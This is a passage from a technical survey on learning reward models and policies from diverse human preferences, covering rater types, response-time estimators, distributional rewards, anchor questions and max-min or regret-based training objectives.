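The authors conclude that binary comparisons are insufficient however large the dataset, which is true if each rater makes only one comparison. They note that many varied comparisons from one rater would identify her weights, but that she would have to make at least as many comparisons as there are weights, which is infeasible for a reward model with many weights. An analyst who wants only the types needs much less data from each person because she can pool data from people of the same type, as in the example of the riders at the junctions.

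Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each rater made a single choice. They fitted types with EM and trained a language model for each. Switching from two-way to three-way choices raised accuracy from 52 to 58 per cent and from 55 to 58 per cent for the opposed types, but lowered it from 65 to 63 per cent for the third. Models trained with the true types known reached between 71 and 77 per cent, so although three-way choices can identify the types in theory, most of the practical problem remained unsolved.

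In a three-way choice, people may judge a and b differently when c is also shown, for example by favouring whichever option looks like the compromise. None of these simulations could expose this weakness. Tomlinson and Benson study such context effects in their work on choice. An analyst who ignores context effects would mistake them for differences between people.

### Information about who answered

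A developer can also keep collecting pairwise comparisons but record more about the raters. Shirali and colleagues study how much this helps when the goal is a single language model that maximizes the average reward. They focus on direct alignment, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The best-known such method, direct preference optimization (DPO), infers a response's reward from how much training has raised its probability.

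The developer can use two labels from each rater, possibly on unrelated prompts, to estimate how much raters differ. She trains a model to predict how often one person makes both of two given choices. Applying the model to the same choice twice gives the variance between raters, so she doesn't need the repeated questions described earlier. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the model generalizes.

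Shirali and colleagues convert this into an estimate $V$ of the variance of the reward gap, and use it to correct the formula that DPO fits:

$$P(a\succ b)\approx\Lambda(\Delta)+\tfrac12\Lambda''(\Delta)\,V,$$

where $\Delta$ is the average gap. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of raters favour A by 1 point and 30 per cent favour B by 5, so $\Delta=-0.8$. The uncorrected formula predicts that A wins 31 per cent of comparisons, and the corrected one predicts 41 per cent. The true figure is 51. The correction is an approximation for mild disagreement and closes only about half the gap here.

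Labels from every type on every pair make an exact method possible. Suppose the types are equally common and follow Bradley–Terry, and that $\Delta_u$ is type $u$'s gap between a and b. Dividing the probability that all types pick a by the probability that all pick b gives

$$\frac{\prod_u\Lambda(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u\Lambda(-\Delta_u)}=\exp\Big(\sum_u\Delta_u\Big).$$

Among unanimous pairs, the log odds therefore equal the average gap times the number of types. A developer who trains only on those pairs and adjusts the scale to match will converge on the policy that is best for the average reward.

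This method discards every pair on which the types disagree, which can be most of the data. Two types with gaps of $+1$ and $-5$ agree on 27 per cent of answers, and ten types who each choose at random would agree on 0.2 per cent. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss (the quantity that training minimizes) that depends on the two responses only through the trained and original models' probabilities must ignore these pairs, or it will converge on the wrong policy. Intuitively, the frequency of a split such as "types 1 and 2 pick a, the rest pick b" depends on the individual gaps, and the same average gap can go with many different frequencies. The training signal from split answers would therefore not cancel at the right policy.

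They suggest getting round this by fitting a reward for each type, averaging the rewards, relabelling the comparisons with the average and then training directly. That uses all the data but requires a reward model per type. It also requires knowing everyone's type, which the developer didn't know to begin with.

One test used real prompts and three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training on unanimous labels raised agreement with the true average reward from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent for reward models and from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent for direct alignment. But the researchers redrew the three types' answers to each pair until all three agreed, so the comparison leaves out the cost of the labels a real developer would have thrown away.

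### Response times

People tend to answer quickly when they feel strongly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to recover the average reward from anonymous raters who each make one choice.

They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. Evidence accumulates as a random walk whose drift $v$ is the rater's reward gap between the two options, and she answers when the walk reaches $+b$ or $-b$. If we ignore response times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, and she picks the first option with probability $\Lambda(2bv)$. In the earlier example, the minority would tend to pick B quickly and the majority would choose more slowly, so response times contain the information about intensity that the choices lack.

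Let $z$ be $+1$ or $-1$ for the option chosen and $t$ the time taken. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight $w_b(t)$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z\,w_b(t)\mid v\big]=v\quad\text{for every }v.$$

The average of $z\,w_b(t)$ over raters is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average gap, however the gaps are distributed. The derivation relies on the choice and the time being independent for a given drift. The average choice is $\tanh(bv)$, so the weight must average $v/\tanh(bv)$, and solving this condition gives $w_b(t)$. With $b=1$, an undecided rater takes one unit of time on average. An answer after a quarter of a unit has a weight of 3.0, an answer after one unit has a weight of 0.16, and an answer after two units has a weight of less than 0.01.

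The developer can estimate the unknown $b$ from the fastest answers, because in the model they depend mainly on how far the evidence must move to reach the boundary and hardly at all on the drift. When responses are described by features, she estimates the average weights by regressing $z\,w_b(t)$ on the feature differences. Echenique and colleagues prove that these estimates converge, assuming bounded rewards, feature differences unrelated to raters' tastes, and one boundary $b$ for all raters.

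The most worrying assumption is that all raters share the same boundary, meaning they need the same amount of evidence before choosing. A careful rater waits for more evidence than a hasty one, and someone who clicks without reading would count as having a very strong preference. Reading time is also a problem for chatbot answers, because most of the delay may reflect the length of the text. The paper discusses adjustments for both problems in its appendices but has no data from people comparing chatbot answers.

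The paper's real data come from 98 people who made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The researchers estimated the weights on money and delay from anonymous samples of these choices, then compared them with the average of the participants' individual estimates. Both methods did well with 5,000 choices. The response-time estimate was about 4 degrees from the target, and the pooled Bradley–Terry fit was between 6 and 7 degrees from it. In simulations with more varied tastes, the pooled fit stopped improving as data accumulated, while the response-time estimate kept getting closer.

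### Choosing a format

The papers do not measure how much work each label takes. For chatbot answers, the number of responses a rater must read is a reasonable proxy, and a best-of-three choice means reading three responses instead of two. Kops and colleagues offer a less demanding option for a developer who knows which responses each type would never pick. In that case, their matching condition is necessary and generically sufficient for choices from a single set of responses to reveal the types' shares.

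| Feedback | What it can identify | Responses read per answer | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| One anonymous pair per rater | Win rates; average weights, but not their spread, if rewards are linear | 2 | Standard practice |
| Anonymous pairs and best-of-three choices | Means and correlations of normally distributed rewards | 2 or 3 | Real preferences for sushi, films and jokes, converted into choices |
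| Anonymous best-of-three choices with varied features | The whole distribution of weights, if rewards are linear | 3 | Simulated raters |
| Anonymous rankings of four | Two Plackett–Luce types on a fixed list | 4 | Simulated raters |
| One choice from a set, with known exclusions | Shares of the types | At least one per type | Theory only |
| Two pairs linked to one rater | Variance between raters; a better approximation to the average reward | 2 | Simulated raters |
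| Each pair labelled by every type | Average reward, from unanimous pairs | 2 for each type | Simulated types on real prompts |
| One anonymous pair with response time | Average reward | 2, with almost free timing | Real choices about money; no chatbot answers |

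## How to predict a distribution of rewards for each response

A developer who already has anonymous pairwise comparisons usually can't go back and ask for rankings, response times or rater identifiers, but she can change what the reward model outputs. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. The distribution is meant to cover the rewards that different raters or labelling criteria would give the response, so a wide distribution indicates that labels conflict. Its width does not represent uncertainty from limited data, so collecting more comparisons should not make it disappear.

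### Two models of the distribution

In the mean-and-variance model, a neural network gives each response $a$ a mean $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(a)$, and the reward of $a$ to a random rater is normal with those values. The model treats the rewards of two responses as independent draws. Their difference is then also normal, and

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

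where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over the observed choices.

Suppose the reward of response $a$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and the reward of response $b$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The difference has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, so $a$ wins with probability $\Phi(0.447)\approx0.67$. If both standard deviations were 1, the probability would be 0.76. The model can fit a nearly even vote with either a small gap between the means or a large spread.

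The categorical model drops the normal shape. It fixes a list of evenly spaced values $u_1<\dots<u_n$ (ten values between 0 and 1 in the experiments) and predicts the probability $p_i(a)$ that a random rater gives response $a$ the value $u_i$. Then

$$P(a\succ b)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}p_i(a)\,p_j(b)\,o_{ij},\qquad o_{ij}=\begin{cases}1&u_i>u_j\\ \tfrac12&u_i=u_j\\ 0&u_i<u_j.\end{cases}$$

This version can represent a response that half the raters love and half hate by putting weight on the highest and lowest values. A normal distribution with the same mean would peak in the middle, where no rater's value lies.

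### The explained variance

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize a dataset by the share of the variation in rewards that comes from differences between responses:

$$r^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_a[\mu(a)]}{\operatorname{Var}_a[\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}_a[\sigma(a)^2]}.$$

A value near 1 means the response's text nearly determines its reward. A low value means much of the variation comes from hidden context.

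They first tried the method on simulated responses represented by numbers $a$ between 0 and 1. Everyone values a response below 0.8 at $a$. Above 0.8, the reward is $2a$ half the time and zero the other half, so the average reward is always $a$. Both versions of the model correctly gave the responses above 0.8 wide distributions. The ordinary pooled reward followed win rate, as the Borda theorem predicts, which puts a response at 1 about level with one at 0.45. The true $r^2$ in this population is only about 0.34, although raters agree completely on four-fifths of the responses. A low $r^2$ can therefore come from a few divisive responses, and a developer should check which responses have the widest distributions.

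The main test used Anthropic's mixed data on helpfulness and harmlessness. In the original data, a model could infer the criterion from the prompt, because most harmful requests were in the harmlessness half. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original raters, it agreed with them 63 per cent of the time.

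| Labels used for training | $r^2$, mean-and-variance model | $r^2$, categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In each column, $r^2$ is lowest for the combined data, so both models detect the mixing. But the researchers deliberately built the conflict into the data, and the drop would probably be smaller where prompts make the criterion clear. No fixed cutoff would work for both models, because 0.53 is the value for a single criterion in one column and for the mixture in the other. Part of this difference probably arises because the categorical model's training rewards spreading probability over more values, which lowers its $r^2$. A developer should compare datasets only under the same model and training settings.

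### Choosing by a low quantile

The developer can also choose more cautiously by scoring each response by a low quantile of its distribution instead of the mean. For example, the 1 per cent quantile is the value that only 1 per cent of draws fall below. In the worked comparison, it is $1-2.326\times2\approx-3.65$ for $a$ and $-2.33$ for $b$, so the cautious rule prefers $b$. It also prefers $b$ at any other quantile below about 16 per cent.

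Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this rule on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. Many of them work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. They took 187 pairs of responses to such prompts, one safe and one unsafe, and counted how often each reward model scored the unsafe response higher.

| Reward model | Labels | Unsafe response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
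|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring responses by a low quantile instead of the mean cut the categorical model's errors from 60 pairs to 25, compared with 47 for the standard reward. With the mean, it did worse than the standard reward, so the improvement comes from avoiding responses that might have a low reward, not from better average scores. The mean-and-variance model got only nine fewer pairs wrong than the standard reward, which could be chance.

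These results date from 2023. The reward models were fine-tuned from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the jailbreaks had worked on chatbots of that year. The researchers scored fixed pairs and did not train a chatbot on any of the rewards, so the test does not show what a policy would do when it searches for responses that a cautious reward overrates. They intend the method for data in which nobody recorded the criterion behind each comparison.

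Judging responses by a low quantile of their reward protects people from responses they would hate, but it can deny a minority responses that only they need. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from richer families and don't want to read about a grant for poor students. Suppose that 80 per cent of applicants value the information at −1 and 20 per cent at +10, while everyone values the alternative at 0. The information has the higher average reward, 1.2, but its low quantile is −1, so an assistant that goes by the low quantile would choose the alternative.

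### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited comparisons do not determine these distributions. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that two changes to a mean-and-variance model leave every predicted win rate the same. One adds a constant to all the means, which also leaves Bradley–Terry's predictions the same. The other multiplies all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, so a response's standard deviation could be 2 in one model and 20 in another that fits the comparisons equally well.

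These two changes do little harm by themselves, because both preserve the ranking by any quantile and leave $r^2$, a ratio of variances, unchanged. But in typical data, each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. The data therefore also leave undetermined whether the multiplier differs between prompts, a difference that would change $r^2$.

If a prompt has only one pair of responses, the win rate depends on their variances only through the sum. Swapping the standard deviations in the worked comparison, so that $a$ has 1 and $b$ has 2, still gives 0.67. But the 1 per cent quantiles become −1.33 and −4.65, so the cautious rule now selects $a$ instead of $b$. That pair's votes fit both versions equally well, so the network can divide the variance between the two responses only by generalizing from other prompts.

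The normal shape causes a separate error. A normal model always gives the higher mean to the response that wins more than half of the comparisons, so adding a variance does not recover the population-average reward. In the earlier example with a 70 per cent majority and a minority with intense preferences, A wins 51.4 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher mean, although B has the higher average reward.

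### Two anchor questions

Fang and colleagues propose two yes-or-no questions about each response on its own, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. They treat each question as asking whether the rater's reward exceeds a threshold, $\tau_1$ or $\tau_2$. The probability of a yes to question $k$ is

$$q_k=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu-\tau_k}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, these are two linear equations in two unknowns, and the solution is

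$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+\sigma z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 69 per cent of raters call response $a$ acceptable and 31 per cent call it good, then $z_1=0.5$ and $z_2=-0.5$, which gives a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 1. If the standard deviation were 1 and the mean were still 1, the shares would be 84 and 16 per cent. The anchor questions therefore distinguish the two versions of the worked comparison.

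Fang and colleagues also prove a convergence rate for training on comparisons and anchors together. If the true mean and standard deviation are smooth functions of $d$ features of the response, with smoothness $\alpha$, the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $n$ is the smaller of the number of comparisons and the number of anchored responses. With $\alpha=2$ and ten features, halving the error takes 128 times as much data. A language model represents a response with far more than ten features, so the theorem guarantees that the method converges but doesn't help in choosing a sample size.

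The method assumes that "good" means the same thing to every rater. If one rater is stricter than another, they would seem to disagree even when they want the same things, as happens with numerical ratings.

In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, the model with anchors recovered both the mean and the standard deviation, and it still did better than the same model without anchors when Fang and colleagues corrupted up to 40 per cent of the anchor labels. The experiments on real data are harder to interpret because none of the four datasets, which had several votes per pair, included anchor answers from people. The researchers instead generated the anchors by scoring each response with an existing reward model, Skywork, or with one of two DeepSeek language models, and setting the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

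Each response gets only one such score, which contains no information about how much people disagree about the response. The anchors may instead improve the model by giving it the judge's estimate of quality. On MultiPref, with a language model of 3 billion parameters, anchors raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 73.2 per cent to between 78.4 and 82.1 per cent. Skywork alone scores 93.1 per cent on that benchmark. The baselines did not include a Bradley–Terry model trained with the same scores, which would have been a useful comparison.

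Fang and colleagues also repeated the test of caution, using their model to pick the best of several responses. Choosing by a lower quantile gave responses that a separate, stronger reward model scored higher. When they trained a policy on the rewards, the anchored versions did not degrade, while the normal model without anchors soon did as the policy exploited errors in the reward. Both results are evidence that the fitted spread identifies responses whose scores are unreliable, but weaker evidence that it measures disagreement between people.

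### Random strength of preference

Economists call the earlier logit with random slopes a mixed logit. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, apply a restricted version to direct preference optimization. All raters share one reward, but the strength $\beta$ with which they respond to it is random:

$$P(a\succ b)=\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\Lambda\big(\beta\,(r(a)-r(b))\big)\big].$$

The distribution of $\beta$ is lognormal or gamma, and training estimates it along with the language model.

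Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.2 for half the choices and 3 for the other half. A gap of 1 then gives $a$ a 75 per cent chance, and a gap of 5 gives it 87 per cent. A model with a fixed $\beta$ chosen to match the 75 per cent would give 99.6 per cent at a gap of 5. When one response is much better, the mixture therefore gives contradictory labels a higher probability than the fixed-$\beta$ model does, and such labels change the language model less.

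Because $\beta$ is always positive, every rater prefers the same response on average. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their method models how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is. The method is close to the earlier null hypothesis in which raters differ only in how careful they are, except that $\beta$ varies by comparison rather than by rater.

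They tested the method with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters on PRISM, a dataset built to capture differences in values. GPT-4-Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to those from before preference training 59.6 per cent of the time with the lognormal version and 62.3 per cent with the gamma version, against 51.1 per cent with ordinary direct preference optimization. With a smaller model, the gains over ordinary direct preference optimization were about 3 points. On Anthropic's data, the lognormal version raised the rate by about 2 points with each model, but the gamma version lowered it from 69.3 to 58.2 per cent with the first and from 71.6 to 54.9 per cent with the second.

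Imai and colleagues also propose the fitted variance of $\beta$ as a measure of how much preferences vary in a dataset. It fell quickly on Anthropic's data and more slowly on PRISM and Community Alignment. But these curves are for the gamma version, which did much worse than the ordinary method on Anthropic's data, so the low variance there may result from poor training. It is also doubtful that the variance can be identified, because if each prompt has only one pair of responses, a flexible reward with a fixed $\beta$ can match any win rate by changing the gap between the two rewards.

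### Inferring a rater's hidden variable

If the data do link several choices to each rater, the model can use those choices to narrow the distribution. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives each rater an unobserved vector $z$ and makes the reward depend on both $z$ and the response. An encoder network takes a few of the rater's past comparisons and outputs a normal distribution $q(z)$. A second network takes a draw from that distribution and a response, and returns a reward.

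Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log P(\text{her choices}\mid z)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big),$$

where the last term is a penalty that grows as $q$ moves away from a standard normal distribution shared by everyone. With $\lambda=1$ this is the same kind of lower bound on the likelihood that EM uses. The encoder's distribution replaces the responsibilities, and $z$ can vary continuously instead of taking one of $K$ values. For a new rater, the encoder needs only a few comparisons and no further training.

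*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes an updated implementation that uses an attention layer to combine a rater's past comparisons. It predicts using only the mean of $q$, with the variance set to zero, which makes scores consistent but hides how uncertain the predictions may be for a rater with only two comparisons. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) extends the approach to federated learning, where each user's data are stored separately, and estimates a separate $q$ for each user.

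The encoder can fail by ignoring the rater. In the earlier example, two equal camps favour opposite answers 90 per cent of the time. Encoding a rater's camp with certainty adds a penalty of at least $\log2\approx0.69$ when $\lambda=1$, and improves the log-probability of each predicted answer by about 0.37 on average. The model therefore has to predict at least two answers per rater to outweigh the penalty. With short records or a large $\lambda$, the model may do better to give everyone the same distribution, so the reward no longer depends on the person.

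Kim and Kim found this failure, called posterior collapse, when they trained models with variational preference learning (*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Any developer can use their check, which is to reverse all of a rater's choices, creating an imaginary rater with opposite tastes, and compare the encoder's outputs for the two. If the outputs are the same, the encoder has learned nothing about raters. The outputs differed on a simple dataset where training succeeded, and Kim and Kim base a revised training method on that contrast.

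### What separate distributions leave out

A separate reward distribution for each response doesn't show whether the people who like one response also like another. Suppose half the raters like short answers and half dislike them. Two short answers, $a$ and $b$, have rewards of 4 and 3 for the first half and −2 and −3 for the second. Everyone prefers $a$ by one point, so noise-free raters would all choose it. A model that draws the two rewards independently predicts that $a$ wins only 75 per cent of the time, because it sometimes compares the first half's reward for $b$ with the second half's reward for $a$. To match the raters' votes, training must shrink the spreads of the predicted distributions, and the model will then understate how divisive short answers are.

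A model of types avoids this error because each type has a reward for every response. A model that gives each rater a vector $z$ also avoids it, because $z$ affects her rewards for all responses at once. The correlated probit fitted to best-of-three choices also represents correlations between rewards for different responses, but only for a fixed list of items.

The links between a person's rewards for different responses don't matter if a developer wants the policy with the highest average reward and already has the right means. Nor do they matter if she is choosing one response to one prompt and cares only about how its reward is spread over people. They matter when the policy answers many prompts. Suppose one policy always upsets the same tenth of users, and another upsets a different tenth on each prompt. The distribution of rewards for each response can be identical under the two policies,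 so scoring by a low quantile gives them the same result. But after 20 prompts, the first policy has upset a tenth of its users 20 times each, while the second has upset each user about twice.

Links also matter when a developer can offer several responses or release several models, as they did for the restaurant choosing two kinds of sushi.

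## How to fit several reward models to comparisons and train one policy

A developer who has several comparisons from each rater can instead fit one reward model per type. If she can release only one language model, she needs a single policy to serve types that disagree. Two sensible objectives can favor different responses given the same fitted rewards, so the choice of objective matters at least as much as the fitting.

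### Training for the worst-off type

MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, works as follows:

1. **Start** with $K$ reward models and a set of comparisons that records who made each one.
2. **Assign raters.** Put each rater in the type whose reward model gives the highest probability to all her choices together, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. **Refit** each reward model on the comparisons of its own raters.
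4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3 until the fit settles.
5. **Find the worst-off type.** Estimate how well the current policy does under each reward model.
6. **Update the policy** by reinforcement learning on the reward of the type that does worst.
7. **Repeat** steps 5 and 6 for a fixed number of rounds.

Steps 2 to 4 are EM with hard assignment. They ignore the types' shares, so a rater whose few choices fit two types almost equally well may land in a very rare one. Steps 5 to 7 pursue the max-min objective,

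$$\max_\pi\ \min_k\ J_k(\pi),\qquad J_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k]-\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the responses that $\pi$ produces. As before, a large $\lambda$ means a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

### What a single reward costs a group

Type $k$'s own best policy, $\pi_k$, multiplies each original probability by $\exp(\lambda r_k)$ and rescales. Substituting this into $J_k$ gives the exact cost to type $k$ of any other policy:

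$$J_k(\pi_k)-J_k(\pi)=\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k).$$

In the earlier pair of responses, 70 per cent of raters favour one by 1 point and 30 per cent favour the other by 5. If the original model gives the two equal probability and $\lambda=1$, a policy trained on the pooled reward produces the majority's favourite 51.4 per cent of the time. Each member of the majority then loses 0.11 points, and each member of the minority loses 1.88.

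Chakraborty and colleagues extend their lower bound on the error in the pooled reward's parameters to this cost, for rewards that are linear in some features. For group $u$ with share $w_u$, they state it as

$$J_u(\pi_u)-J_u(\pi_{\text{pooled}})\ \ge\ \frac{c\,\lambda^2}{64\,L\,D^2}\;\varepsilon\,(1-w_u).$$

Here $D$ is the largest length of a feature vector, $c$ measures how much the features vary, and $L$ depends on the smallest probability that the policies give to any response. The term $\varepsilon$ measures how much the group's choices differ from everyone else's. With two groups, it is the distance between the two groups' choice probabilities.

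The proof contains errors in its constants. For example, it squares $D$ but not $\varepsilon(1-w_u)$, although the preceding lemma requires squaring both. For a group with a 20 per cent share and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the last factor should be 0.16 instead of 0.4. The qualitative conclusion still holds, because under the exact formula a group loses nothing only when the pooled policy is the same as its own.

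### Results with simulated raters

In their first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied 80 per cent of the preferences, always favouring the more positive review, and the other 20 per cent always favoured the shorter one. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two goals were easy to combine because the majority's preferences did not depend on length and the minority's did not depend on sentiment.

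The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and raters whose tastes did conflict. GPT-4 again played the raters. Some favoured answers that a primary school pupil could follow, for example, while others favoured answers that only a doctoral student could follow. Chakraborty and colleagues set the number of types to two, and by the fourth round the algorithm had sorted every rater correctly. GPT-4 then compared each trained model with the original on 50 prompts, and the table gives the trained models' win rates in per cent. In the last row, raters with the first taste in each pair outnumbered those with the second by ten to one.

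| Training | Simple | Expert | Concise | Detailed | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| One reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

With unequal groups, the single reward left the minority worse off than the original model did in all three pairs. But Chakraborty and colleagues fitted the max-min rewards to equal groups, so the second row is a fairer comparison, and there the gains for the second taste are 2 to 8 points. Each win rate comes from about 50 judgements and has a standard error of about 7 points, so gains this small could be chance. They also did not train a separate policy for each taste, which would have shown how much each group gives up by sharing one.

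### Three objectives on one example

Suppose a developer must choose one of three responses. A gives type 1 a reward of 3 and type 2 a reward of 0, B gives them 2 and 1.5, and C gives them 0 and 3. The worst-off type gets 0 from A, 1.5 from B and 0 from C, so max-min selects B.

Suppose we add 3 to all of type 2's rewards, a change that no comparison can detect. Type 2's reward is then at least 3 for every option and type 1's is never higher than type 2's, so max-min selects A. The outcome therefore depends on an arbitrary constant in the second reward model. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of max-min without normalization, because if one reward model scores every response lower than the others do, the policy will mostly optimize that model's reward.

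Regret avoids this problem. A type's regret for a response is the reward it gives its favourite response minus the reward it gives this one, so a constant added to all of a type's rewards cancels. Type 1's regrets for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3, and type 2's are 3, 1.5 and 0. B has the smallest maximum regret, 1.5, with or without the added constant.

Regret still depends on scale. If type 1's rewards were four times as large, its regret for B would be 4 and the rule would select A, as it would for any factor above 3. Differences that large are realistic, since people's slopes in the tilted-bar task differed by a factor of six.

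| Objective | Rewards as given | Type 2's rewards plus 3 | Type 1's rewards times 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest minimum reward | B | A | B |
| Smallest maximum regret | B | B | A |
| Largest average, equal shares | B | B | A |

The developer could rescale each type's rewards to run from 0 to 1, but then responses that nobody would choose affect the result. Suppose she adds a fourth response worth 0 to type 1 and −9 to type 2. After rescaling, type 2's regret for A falls to 0.25 while type 1's regret for B stays at 0.33, and the rule selects A.

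The average also depends on the types' shares, and selects B only if type 1 makes up 43 to 60 per cent of the population. Otherwise it selects the larger type's favourite. In the earlier pair with the intense minority, all three objectives select the minority's favourite (max-min does so if each type's rewards average zero), but the pooled reward does not.

### A policy for each type, without reward models

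Chidambaram and colleagues skip the reward models and train one policy per type directly with DPO. Their method, EM-DPO, starts from copies of the original model and an initial grouping of raters by k-means. It then alternates between two steps:

- **Compute responsibilities.** Under DPO, a policy's implied reward for a response is $\frac1\lambda\log(\pi_k/\pi_0)$. These rewards take the place of a fitted reward model in the usual EM formula.
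- **Train the policies.** Each copy trains on everyone's comparisons, weighted by the raters' responsibilities for that type.

Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, which assigns each rater to a single type, the method gives each rater a probability of belonging to each type. It also accepts choices among three or more responses, which make the types easier to identify than pairwise comparisons do.

The DPO formula leaves an unknown constant for each prompt, which would make the max-min objective meaningless here. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore seek the policy that minimizes the largest regret of any type, where type $k$'s regret is $R_k=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[r_k]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_k]$. Minimizing this directly requires generating text from the new policy throughout training and scoring it with every type's policy. To reduce computation, they also give a version that trains the new policy by DPO on the original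 comparisons, weighting each one by $\sum_k\omega_k\rho_{ik}$, where $\rho_{ik}$ is the responsibility of type $k$ for rater $i$ and $\omega_k$ is type $k$'s weight. After every few batches, the method measures each type's regret and sets $\omega_k$ in proportion to $\exp(\eta R_k)$, so types with more regret get more weight.

They tested this on questions from international opinion surveys. They simulated 1,500 raters from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each answering 32 questions, with answers drawn in proportion to those recorded for the rater's country. They used validation data to choose the number of types, which was four. For each country, they then reported the accuracy of the policy that suited it best. The average was 73.5 per cent, compared with 73.0 for a single ordinary DPO policy and 74.0 for policies trained with the true countries known, so types had little room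 to help on this dataset.

The results for the combined policy look stronger. Its largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for picking one of the four policies at random for each answer. On a second dataset, with simulated personalities, the three figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. But regret is calculated from the fitted policies, so a low figure does not show that the raters would be satisfied.

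The reweighting may also explain less of the improvement than it seems to. The experiments used $\eta = 0.01$, and with regrets of this size the update as printed keeps the types' weights within a few per cent of one another. When those weights are equal, every rater has the same weight, because her responsibilities sum to one, and the procedure is ordinary DPO. If the update instead accumulates over the 20 rounds, the weights could differ by a factor of about two. Chidambaram and colleagues do not report a run with equal weights, which would separate the effect of reweighting from that of longer training.

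### Types of comparison instead of types of rater

Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, also fit several policies with a version of EM, but they attach the hidden type to each comparison. The responsibility of policy $k$ for a comparison is

$$q_k=\frac{w_k(x)\,\Lambda\big(r_k(a)-r_k(b)\big)}{\sum_jw_j(x)\,\Lambda\big(r_j(a)-r_j(b)\big)},$$

where the rater chose $a$ over $b$ and $x$ is the prompt. In Mix-DPO the weights $w_k$ are the same for every prompt. In MoE-DPO a small network predicts them from the prompt, and it could also use information about the user. Nothing in the formula links two comparisons by the same person, so the method throws away the evidence in panel data. It suits datasets that mix tasks or labelling criteria, and the experiments are of that kind.

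For Mix-DPO, Bohne and colleagues trained GPT-2 on film reviews that three scoring functions had compared, one for positive sentiment, one for informativeness and one for grammar. With three output layers on a shared network, the mixture scored higher than ordinary DPO on sentiment (0.654 against 0.610) and grammar (0.241 against 0.216), but lower on informativeness (0.326 against 0.363). Three separate networks scored higher than the shared version on all three criteria, with 0.664 for sentiment, 0.465 for grammar and 0.350 for informativeness. The shared version hardly separated the criteria, as each layer's average responsibility for its own criterion started at one third and ended at 0.31, 0.34 or 0.35.

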